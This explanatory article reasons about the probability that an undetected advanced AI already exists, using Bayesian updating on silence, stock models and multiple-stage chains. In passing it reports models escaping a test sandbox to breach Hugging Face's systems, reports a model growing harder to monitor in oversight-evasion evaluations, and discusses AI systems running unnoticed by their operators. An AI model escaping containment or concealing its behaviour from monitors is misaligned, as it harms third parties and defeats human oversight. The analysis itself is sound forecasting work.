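# Estimating the probability that an undetected advanced AI already exists

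## What counts as an undetected advanced AI

An undetected advanced AI is an AI system that already exists, exceeds some stated level of ability, and is unknown to some stated group of people. There is no authoritative estimate of the probability that such a system exists. The evidence is thin, as it would be for anything hidden. More fundamentally, the question has no single answer until whoever asks it specifies how capable the AI must be and who must be unaware of it.

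The definitions of "advanced" and "undetected" can change the probability from near certain to very small. If "advanced" means slightly better than the best model on sale, and "undetected" means that the public has not seen it, then such an AI exists for a while before almost any major launch, because laboratories finish training their models before they release them. If "advanced" instead means better than skilled people at nearly everything, and "undetected" means that even the staff who run the computers are unaware of it, then someone who readily accepts the first claim can still find this one absurd.

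The required level of ability can be relative or absolute. On a relative scale, the hidden AI has to outperform every publicly known system. This standard rises as public systems improve, so a secret system that outclassed all public models in 2023 would trail far behind them by late 2026 and no longer count, even if no one had ever found it. An absolute scale sets a fixed level, usually general AI (more often called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. That level is fixed in principle, but people disagree about where it lies, and the disagreement became prominent in September 2026.

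Those unaware of an advanced AI could include the public, rival states, the developer's own management, and the operators who run the system day to day. These groups do not learn about a system in a fixed order. A foreign intelligence service may know of a project that the public has never heard of, while a laboratory's managers may know a model well but not know what it did overnight.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

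An *unreleased model* is a model that a known laboratory has and uses, but whose abilities the public does not know. A borderline example emerged in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than its newly released flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify the result. The public learned that the internal model existed and one thing it could do, but the model still fits the definition because most of its abilities stayed unknown.

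A *secret project* is a state, company or group that is building or running advanced AI through a programme unknown to outsiders. Any current example that outsiders could name would no longer qualify, so the example here is imaginary. A defence ministry openly licenses a commercial model for office work and, in a closed facility, trains a much stronger descendant of it to break codes. Outsiders know about the ministry, the supplier and the original model, but not that the codebreaking programme exists. This differs from an unreleased model, where journalists and regulators at least know whom to ask.

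An *unsupervised system* is an AI that runs or acts without the knowledge of the people responsible for it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during testing and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, lists the incident among the reasons for growing public worry. It is a borderline case because OpenAI's staff had built the models and started the test, so they knew the models existed even if they missed some of what the models did. A clearer and more alarming case would be a copy running on machines that nobody at the company knew about.

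An *unrecognised general AI* is a publicly known system that meets a definition of general AI but is not widely accepted as one. GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate. Because such a system is publicly known, it cannot also be an AI more capable than any publicly known system, and its existence would not settle whether any of the other three versions exists. The list includes this version because someone who asks whether general AI "already exists without our knowing" may well mean this.

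The versions can overlap. A copy of an unreleased model running outside its laboratory's control would also count as an unsupervised system, so adding the four probabilities would not give the correct total.

### Whether public models are already general AI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more direct in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring the milestone, he answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given the term legal force) and that he now saw it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026),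 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that the term had become marketing.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had said much the same in March, when he took AGI to mean an AI able to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that benchmark, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", a remark quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked about Huang's financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That incentive is a good reason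 to give Huang's word little weight, but it doesn't affect whether Astra meets any particular definition.

The AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It tried to fill this gap by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The results matched these tests only in part. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It did not credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different system had produced it, and abilities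 spread across several systems do not make any one of them general. The Society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

The most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. When OpenAI's own interface preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions in this second set-up than the median human player on 96% of levels, measured against about 500 members of the public.

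ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the action counts are directly relevant to that definition. It still wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules, and the real world is neither small nor closed. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, described the issue as a lack of evidence in a comment in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

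Two Australian critics quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reject OpenAI's claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects Astra to fail at "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do", a prediction that testing could disprove. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as machines that work on their own and do better than people at most "economically valuable work", but she responds that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has elsewhere spoken of systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, and smarter at what. Further tests of Astra could not resolve her objection, because she concludes that nobody has a definition stable enough to judge it by.

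The range of definitions on offer is wide, and Astra's status follows almost mechanically from the choice among them. At the lenient end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued back in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the key property was generality and that the language models of the day had it, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, reached the same verdict in *Nature* early in 2026 by a more demanding route. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of their essay, sets out three tiers of evidence:

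- adequate conversation and basic literacy, the level of the Turing test;
- expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and his co-authors hold that the leading models already meet the first two. They do not require the last, since hardly any human would meet it, yet people still regard humans as generally intelligent.

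*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities and gives each a weight of 10%. A model with flawless mathematics but no capacity to store new long-term memories therefore cannot score above 90%, so a system can astonish specialists and still fall short. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, though these figures are now dated. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, instead listed ten feats, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours, and proposed treating success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that critics keep moving the goalposts and that several of the ten feats look more like superintelligence than general intelligence. The second complaint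 has some force, because few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* essay, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the same behaviour can come from quite different capacities. They cite an old experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. This does not show that pigeons reason abstractly. They also charge that developers train models on the tests, or on material much like them. They wrote before Astra, and this charge is weaker when the test consists of unfamiliar games that the player must work out from scratch. Their main objection would still apply however high a model scored, because if behaviour alone cannot establish general intelligence, no test score can.

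Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates generality from level of ability, which helps explain why the two camps so rarely agree. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow domain, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas judges by generality, while most people who say "not yet" judge by ability or require a high level of both.

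Economists have proposed a test that doesn't rely on psychology. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that the clearest sign of AGI would be in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so the growth of 5%, 10% or more that the heads of the laboratories talk about would push them towards 10%. Real rates are far below that. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect an economic transformation soon, but a system could match a well-educated adult in every respect and still take years to change the growth rate.

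The probability that general AI already exists unrecognised therefore depends mostly on how the term is defined. For example, a follower of Chen and a follower of Marcus could study the same score sheets and answer 95% and 5% (invented figures), and no leaked document would bring them closer together. Some facts also remain uncertain. The Next Web relays a finding by *Fortune* that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate (the share of answers with made-up content), which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The 37-point gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores matters more, because it means that a sensible test can miss much of what a public model can do. Better measurement could settle such questions and shift the estimate somewhat, but a change of definition can move it from one end of the scale to the other.

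### The terms of the calculation

Whether an unreleased model, a secret project or an unsupervised system exists is a question of fact, and the natural tool for it is Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before counting a particular piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. A *base rate* is the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases, and it often serves as the prior. *Odds* are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4 (0.2 divided by 0.8). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

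In odds form the theorem is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and the vertical bar for "given":

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The probability of H and E together equals both P(H) × P(E | H) and P(E) × P(H | E), so P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the same equation for "not H" cancels P(E) and gives the odds form. The odds form is practical because nobody has to work out how probable the evidence was overall.

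Suppose a colleague has not answered an email by noon, and you want to estimate the probability that she is on leave. Using made-up numbers, say she takes leave on one working day in ten. That base rate gives prior odds of 1 to 9. She fails to answer by noon 90% of the time when she is on leave and 30% of the time when she is at work, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The posterior odds are 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Her silence makes leave a good deal more likely, but she is still probably at work. If she missed noon only 3% of the time when at work, the ratio would be 30, the posterior odds would be 30 to 9, and the probability that she is on leave would be about 77%. The same unanswered email is stronger evidence of leave when it would be more surprising from someone at work.

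The lack of any exposure so far is evidence against a hidden AI, because there would be nothing to expose if none existed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely it is that somebody would have exposed such an AI by now if it did exist.

### What a higher threshold does

Raising the capability threshold either lowers the prior probability that an undetected advanced AI exists or leaves it unchanged, because every AI that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones. Estimating how much the probability falls requires evidence.

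The rule that a higher bar is never more likely to be met than a lower one holds only when both bars measure the same thing. It can fail when systems are compared on two dimensions, as Musser does. A secret system that breaks codes better than any human but can do nothing else is more capable than the public models in one respect and far less general. A broad assistant with middling abilities is more general than the codebreaker but worse at breaking codes. Neither category contains the other, so logic alone doesn't determine which is more probable. A probability estimate therefore has to specify in what respect the system is "more advanced".

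The choice of definition affects the prior for a hidden general AI as well as for an unrecognised one. People who accept Chen's standard believe that the leading public models are already general AI, so a secret project would only need to equal what several companies sell, and the prior for a hidden general AI is correspondingly high. The prior is much lower for someone who requires all ten of Hendrycks's abilities at full strength and thinks no public model is close, because a hidden group would need to have overtaken every known laboratory. Two people could therefore start from very different priors even if they agreed about chips, budgets and spy agencies.

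A higher threshold could make detection more or less likely. More capable systems have tended to need more equipment. According to Fried, OpenAI told reporters that Astra came out of its largest training run to date, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, at a site in Texas. A group using the same method to get the same abilities would have to hide a similar amount of equipment, along with its purchases and electricity use. A stronger system also does more conspicuous things when it is used. Both factors should make detection more likely as the threshold rises.

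Yet greater ability can also help a system stay hidden. At the same launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. It called the decline in monitorability serious, but said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. Astra therefore became harder to monitor even as its physical footprint grew. Owners also have more reason to keep a system secret the more it is worth to them.

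Whether a larger, more capable AI is easier or harder to detect probably depends on what has to be hidden. A secret project has to hide its buildings and supply chain from outsiders, which is harder at greater scale. An unsupervised system inside a large laboratory doesn't have to hide its use of chips and power, because its operators already expect heavy use of both. It would have to hide its behaviour, which is easier for a more capable system.

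## How the calculation is set up

The calculation estimates the probability that a hidden advanced AI exists, given that nobody has exposed one. H is the hypothesis that such an AI exists, and S, the silence, is the fact that no credible evidence of one has appeared so far. The calculation needs the prior probability of H, written π, and two other numbers. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a hidden AI of the stated kind would have come to light by now if it existed. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that a credible but mistaken report would have appeared by now if there were no hidden AI, for example because of a skilful forgery.

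### Updating on silence

Suppose, for illustration, that π is 10%, d is 50% and f is zero. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 100 contain a hidden AI and 900 do not. In 50 of the 100, somebody has exposed the AI. The other 50 are silent, as are all 900 worlds without one. An observer who has heard nothing is in one of these 950 silent worlds, 50 of which contain a hidden AI, so the probability that the observer's world contains one is 50/950, or 5.3%.

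In general, the probability of a hidden AI together with silence is π(1 − d), and the probability of no hidden AI together with silence is (1 − π)(1 − f). Bayes's theorem divides the former by the sum of the two:

P(H | S) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With the same 10% prior and no false alarms, a d of 90% gives 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, and a d of 99% gives 0.001/0.901, or 0.11%. When the prior is small, the answer is roughly π × (1 − d), so it is nearly proportional to the miss probability, 1 − d. Raising d from 99% to 99.9% therefore cuts the answer about tenfold, much as lowering the prior from 10% to 1% would.

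False alarms usually matter less. If f is 20% and d is 50%, the posterior rises from 5.3% to 6.5%, because some of the worlds without a hidden AI have had a false alarm and so no longer count as silent. This assumes d is the chance of any credible alarm, true or false, when a hidden AI exists. If d covers only real exposures, and false alarms are independent of them and equally common with or without a hidden AI, then (1 − f) multiplies every term and cancels, so the posterior is the same as when f is zero.

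Wildlife managers use the same calculation to judge whether they have eradicated a species, for example when they have poisoned the rats on an island and then found none with traps and cameras. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in terms of absence, calling d "surveillance sensitivity" and 1 − f "specificity". In one of its examples, managers are 90% sure of success before the search and want to be 99% sure after finding nothing, so they need a search with a 91% chance of detecting any survivors. Similarly, if a search with a 91% chance of detecting a hidden AI found nothing, the probability that one exists would fall from 10% to 1%.

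Managers normally calculate the sensitivity for a single occupied patch of ground, because they are looking for the last survivor, and one rat is harder to find than a colony. Likewise, d should be the chance of exposing a single hidden AI if the hypothesis is that at least one exists. In both cases, each posterior becomes the prior for the next search. If two searches each had a 50% chance of detecting an existing AI and found nothing, they would lower a prior of 10% to 5.3% and then to 2.7%, provided that the second did not share the blind spots of the first.

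A harder problem is setting a prior that doesn't already take the lack of detection into account. Ramsey and colleagues can set theirs before the confirming search begins, using expert opinion, similar eradications or simulations of the poisoning. This isn't possible for a hidden AI, because everyone who states a prior already knows that nobody has found one. Someone might say "10%, because we would surely have heard by now". That 10% is already a posterior, and if it reflects a d of 90%, the prior behind it was about 53%. Putting the 10% through the formula again would give 1.1%, which is too low by a factor of nine.

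Epidemiologists sometimes avoid counting a clean record twice by choosing a starting probability that ignores it. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, used a starting probability of infection of 50% for January 2000, although nobody had ever recorded the parasite in any of the three countries. That is high for a country with no recorded cases, but it means the clean record counts only as evidence and not also as part of the prior. Whether 50% would be a sensible starting probability for a hidden AI depends on the evidence available from forecasts and history.

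### Counting hidden AIs as a stock

It is also possible to estimate the number of hidden AIs from the rate at which they appear and the time each stays undetected:

expected number hidden now = creation rate × mean concealment time

The same rule gives the average number of customers in a shop from the number who arrive per hour and the length of a visit. If creations happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number hidden at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is exp(−expected number). Therefore:

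P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−creation rate × mean concealment time)

An illustrative rate is 0.2 a year, or one new hidden AI every five years on average. If each stays hidden for half a year on average, the expected number hidden at any given time is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. If each stays hidden for five years on average, the expected number is 1 and the chance is 63%.

The 63% is far too high for a young technology, because a stock takes time to build up. If creation became possible only a year ago, nothing can have stayed hidden for five years. Suppose that it became possible T years ago, and that exposure is equally likely at every moment, with mean concealment time c. An AI created u years ago is then still hidden with probability exp(−u/c). Adding this up over every possible age from zero to T changes the expected number to:

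creation rate × c × (1 − exp(−T/c))

At 0.2 creations a year, the chance of at least one hidden AI comes out as follows:

| Mean concealment time | Creation possible for 1 year | For 2 years | Long-run figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 8.3% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Five years | 17% | 28% | 63% |

The correction barely changes the estimate when concealment is short but reduces it greatly when concealment is long. The expected number of undetected systems cannot exceed the creation rate times T, no matter how good the secrecy is. When T is one year, that limit is 0.2.

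Under a relative threshold, a hidden AI also leaves the stock when a public model overtakes it. If exposure happens on average once every five years and overtaking once a year, a hidden AI stays in the stock for an average of 1/(0.2 + 1) years, or ten months. At the same creation rate, the long-run chance that a hidden AI exists is then 15%, down from 63%.

The two methods give nearly the same answer when they use the same facts. In the one-year case with five years' mean concealment, π, the chance that anyone has created a hidden AI at all, is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18.1%. The chance that an AI created at a random moment in that year has already come to light, d, is 9.4%. The silence formula then gives 16.7%, and the calculation from the stock gives 16.6%. The small difference comes from cases where two or more hidden AIs were created, because silence then requires all of them to stay hidden.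 It disappears if d is defined as the chance that at least one of them has come to light.

The stock figure therefore corresponds to the posterior, and using it as the prior in the silence formula would count detection twice. For example, applying a d of 90% to the 9.5% above would wrongly reduce it to 1.0%. For someone certain of both the creation rate and the concealment time, the absence of any detection should not change the stock figure. For everyone else, it is evidence about those two inputs. A long period without a detection suggests that creations are rare or that concealment lasts longer than assumed.

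Disease surveillance can run both calculations at once. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a retrospective study of wild polio in Nigeria, updates the probability of hidden infection month by month. For each month, it takes the probability that the virus was already present, adds the probability that it was newly introduced (centred on 1 in 1,000), subtracts the overlap, and then applies the silence formula. Enough months without a detection would otherwise drive the probability of infection arbitrarily close to zero, but the chance of new introductions makes it level off.

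*An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on polio in Australia, gives the level at which the probability of hidden infection settles. If the chances of introduction and detection are constant and introduction is less likely than detection, the probability just before each round of surveillance settles at the chance of introduction divided by the chance of detection. This is the stock formula in monthly steps, because dividing by a 10% monthly chance of detection is the same as multiplying by an average wait of ten months. With a 1% monthly chance of creation (again an invented figure), the probability settles at 10% before each month's search and 9.1% after it, while the continuous formula gives 9.5%.

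The chance of a new arrival is easy to set too low. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat virus in Georgia and Armenia, first used yearly introduction probabilities of 1% and 5%. When the disease reappeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak, the researchers added another probability.

### The model of clandestine nuclear programmes

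No comparable data exist for hidden AIs, but there is a published model with almost the same structure for secret nuclear weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, wanted to know what happens if AI and 3D printing help states to hide such programmes faster than satellites and inspectors improve at finding them. Their central quantity is the expected number of undetected attempts over a period of T years:

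R(T) = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(Dₜ)] dt, from 0 to T

Here λ(t) is the yearly rate of secret attempts and Pr(Dₜ) is the chance of detecting an attempt made at time t. R is the expected number of undetected attempts, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−R). If AI progress soon levels off, R over ten years is 0.17 and the chance is 16%. If AI capabilities double every seven months, R is 0.40 and the chance is 33%. The chance reaches 76% in a variant where more states make attempts because detection is weak.

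The rate λ starts at 0.05 a year. Allison and Herzog say this fits International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assessments, and they add two rough calculations. In the first, about ten states have full knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle but no weapons, and a 0.5% chance per year for each gives a total rate of 0.05. The second counts four clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year.

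The agreement between 0.05 and 0.06 is less reassuring than it looks, because the historical list contains only programmes that somebody found, which makes 0.06 a rate of discoveries. If detectors catch 90% of attempts, the true rate would be about 0.065, but if they catch half, it would be 0.12. Estimating the number of attempts from the record requires assuming a detection probability, which is the quantity in dispute.

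The detection side rests on an IAEA planning standard, a roughly 90% chance of noticing a significant diversion of nuclear material. That is a target, not a measured success rate, and material missing from an inspected plant is a different quarry from a plant that nobody has declared. Nor does the model stay near 90%. Allison and Herzog score the proliferators' ability to hide at 20 and the detectors' ability at 50, and turn the gap between the scores into a probability:

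Pr(Dₜ) = 0.10 + 0.90 / [1 + exp(0.4 × gap)]

With the starting gap of −30, detectors miss fewer than one attempt in 100,000. They catch 55% of attempts when the scores are level, and only about 12% once the proliferators are ten points ahead. Detection drops from near certainty to near its floor of 10% within a few years, so the ten-year result is close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years after the proliferators draw level. In the fastest scenario they draw level after about 1.1 years, leaving 8.9 years and giving the published figure of 0.40. The crossover date comes from index scores that reflect a general view that detectors are ahead today, not a measurement. Allison and Herzog offer the index as a heuristic, not a prediction, and acknowledge that real decisions to seek the bomb depend on politics and influence one another.

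The 33% is the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected in ten years. The chance that a secret programme exists on any given day could be well below that, because the model counts an undetected attempt for the rest of the decade, even if the programme would have been discovered three years later or shut down. Using the model for secret AI projects would require adding how long a project stays hidden.

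### Chains of conditional steps

People who have no rate to start from often ask instead what would have to happen. For a secret project, somebody has to try to build the AI, succeed, conceal it, and keep it concealed until today. The chance of all four is:

P(try) × P(succeed, given a try) × P(conceal, given success) × P(still hidden, given all of these)

With invented values of 80%, 10%, 50% and 50% for the four factors, the product is 2%. The first three factors multiply to a prior of 4%, and the fourth is the miss probability, so the product is the numerator of the silence formula. It has not been divided by the overall probability of silence. Omitting this division makes little difference when the prior is 4%, but with a prior of 80% and a detection probability d of 50%, the product is 40% while the correct posterior is 67%.

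The AI Futures Project's forecasters use a short chain of this sort in a scenario where states have agreed to limit AI development. To win, a covert project would have to stay undetected and also progress fast enough, and they judge the chance of both to be below 10%. This estimate is for winning under an agreement with monitoring, which is much harder for a covert project than merely existing.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a much longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay competition entry, to estimate the probability that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They gave 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to enough chips and electricity. The other five steps were the chances of avoiding derailment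 by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depression (95%). No single figure looks outlandish, but the product is 0.4%. The judges' estimates ran from about 10% to 45%.

The standard objection to such chains predates the essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticized a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and arrived at a small probability. Its main objection, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that the probability for each later stage must assume that every earlier stage succeeded. A forecaster who assumes Trump won the early stages should also consider how wrong those wins would prove their original view of him, and few people revise their view that thoroughly.

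Treating the steps as independent can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some state is very good at secret AI work. If one is, each of the four steps has a 90% chance of success, and if none is, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 18%, and multiplying four of those gives 0.1%. But success at one step is evidence that a highly competent state exists, which makes success at the next step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 18%, 50%, 82% and 89%, and their product is 6.6%, more than sixty times as high.

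People's reluctance to write down extreme numbers also makes long chains less reliable. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, while ten at 90% multiply to 35%, and few people can tell by introspection whether they believe 80% or 90% for each step. A chain can also require a step that isn't necessary. For example, the four steps above exclude the possibility that an unsupervised system exists without anyone having decided to hide it.

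Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate the objection, admitting that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover the realistic routes and that their probabilities are conditional. They expect chip factories and power plants to be built far faster in a world on course for such AI, but they also expect a higher risk of war and regulation. Including the higher risk is fair, since conditioning can lower the probability of a later step as well as raise it. Their defence of the method is also sound, because the probability that several necessary things all happen is the product of the correct conditional probabilities.

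It is harder to judge whether they conditioned enough. With the 16% for running costs unchanged, their chain would still give only 1.7% even if both software steps were certain. But someone surprised by success at both steps would probably reconsider the 16% too, since it depends partly on how much computing the software needs.

For a secret AI project, success at the early steps can raise or lower the probabilities of the later ones. A state with the money and talent to succeed is probably better than average at keeping secrets, which raises them. But success may also require so many chips that the project becomes harder to conceal, which lowers them. A few steps, with the reasons for each conditional probability written beside it, are easier to check than ten. It helps to ask at each step what one would now believe about the group, given that it has come this far.

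### Adding up the versions

Someone who wants the probability that any hidden AI exists has to combine an unreleased model, a secret project and an unsupervised system, all measured against the same threshold. Because these versions can overlap, the rule for two of them is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With three or more versions, it is easier to take them in order and count only the cases that earlier versions don't cover. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance of an unreleased model above the best public one, a 5% chance of a secret project above it, and a 2% chance of an unsupervised system, all independent of one another. The unreleased model contributes 60 percentage points. The secret project adds 5% of the remaining 40%, or 2 points, and the unsupervised system adds 2% of the remaining 38%, or about 0.8 points. The total is about 62.8%, whereas simply adding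 the three chances gives 67%.

Independence is doubtful here, though. If every unsupervised system is a runaway copy of an unreleased model, the 60% already includes it, and the total is 62%. Whatever the overlap, the total must lie between the largest single figure and the sum of all the figures. The calculation excludes an unrecognised general AI because it isn't hidden.

Almost all of the 62.8% total comes from the most ordinary scenario, an unreleased model. A reader worried about secret military programmes would learn almost nothing from the total and needs the 5% estimate for those programmes instead.

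The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a long list of alternatives can push an estimate up, just as a long list of requirements pushes it down. If someone lists ten separate ways a hidden AI could exist and feels unable to assign any of them less than 5%, the combined probability is 40%, even if the ten are independent. If the right figure for each were 0.5%, the combined probability would be 4.9%.

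## When the absence of evidence counts against a hidden AI

The silence formula treats the lack of any exposure as evidence against a hidden AI. This seems to contradict the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, invoked when searchers failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The saying is wrong as a claim about probability, although it is right if "evidence" means proof, because a failed search rarely rules anything out completely.

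Let E be the appearance of credible evidence of a hidden AI, and H the hypothesis that one exists. Then:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, so if one of them is above the prior, the other must be below it. Anyone who would raise their estimate after seeing a leaked document must therefore lower it, at least slightly, when no document leaks.

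Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) uses this rule against an argument that Earl Warren, later governor of California, made at a congressional hearing in February 1942. Warren called the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that saboteurs were waiting to strike together. But if the lack of sabotage were evidence of a conspiracy, sabotage would have to be evidence against one, which Warren would hardly have accepted.

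Some readers of the essay defended Warren by splitting his hypothesis. There might have been no saboteurs, a few disorganised ones, or a disciplined network under orders to wait. They were right that calm favours the disciplined network over the disorganised saboteurs, but that doesn't make calm evidence of sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 8% chance of a careless hidden AI and a 2% chance of a careful one, and that d, the probability that it would have come to light by now, is 90% for the careless AI and 10% for the careful one. Silence cuts the probability of the careless AI to 0.9% and that of the careful one only to 1.9%. The careful AI now makes up 69% of the remaining probability of a hidden AI, up from 20%, but the total has fallen from 10% to 2.8%. The increase in the careful AI's share is easy to mistake for evidence that a hidden AI exists.

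### How much silence is worth

Under the law of likelihood, the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. The ratio for silence is (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the probability of an alarm if a hidden AI exists and f is the probability of a false alarm if none does. Silence therefore lowers the probability of a hidden AI when d is greater than f, and makes no difference when the two are equal.

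Silence raises the probability of a hidden AI only if d, the chance of credible reports when one exists, is smaller than f, the chance of such reports when none does. Suppose that mistaken but credible reports appear in 30% of worlds without a hidden AI, while the owners of a real one suppress reports of every kind so well that only 10% of their worlds have any. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, which raises a 10% prior to 12.5%. This would require unusually thorough censorship.

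The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is most nearly right when evidence was unlikely to appear in the first place. If two species descend from a common ancestor by gradual change, intermediate animals must once have lived. A fossil of one would strongly support common ancestry, but the lack of one is very weak evidence against it because so few animals fossilise. Likewise, if a hidden AI had only a 1% chance of being discovered, finding no sign of it would lower a 10% prior to about 9.9%, whereas discovering it would settle the matter.

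The number of years without evidence of a hidden AI matters less than whether anyone was looking in the right place. The same is true when judging whether a species is extinct. Nobody has reported a live dodo for about three centuries. The bird was large and flightless and lived on Mauritius, which is now full of people, so a surviving population would almost certainly have been found. The coelacanth, a fish that scientists knew only from fossils, seemed to have been extinct for 65 million years until a fisherman caught one in 1938. Living coelacanths keep to deep water, where few people had looked, so 65 million years without a coelacanth fossil were much weaker evidence of extinction than three centuries without a dodo.

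News coverage causes the same problem. A writer in Illinois Times describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but reporters had given it little coverage. The writer accepts the same reasoning from a sports fan who hears nothing about a star player being traded and concludes that he is still with the team. Reporters and the fan's friends follow such trades closely.

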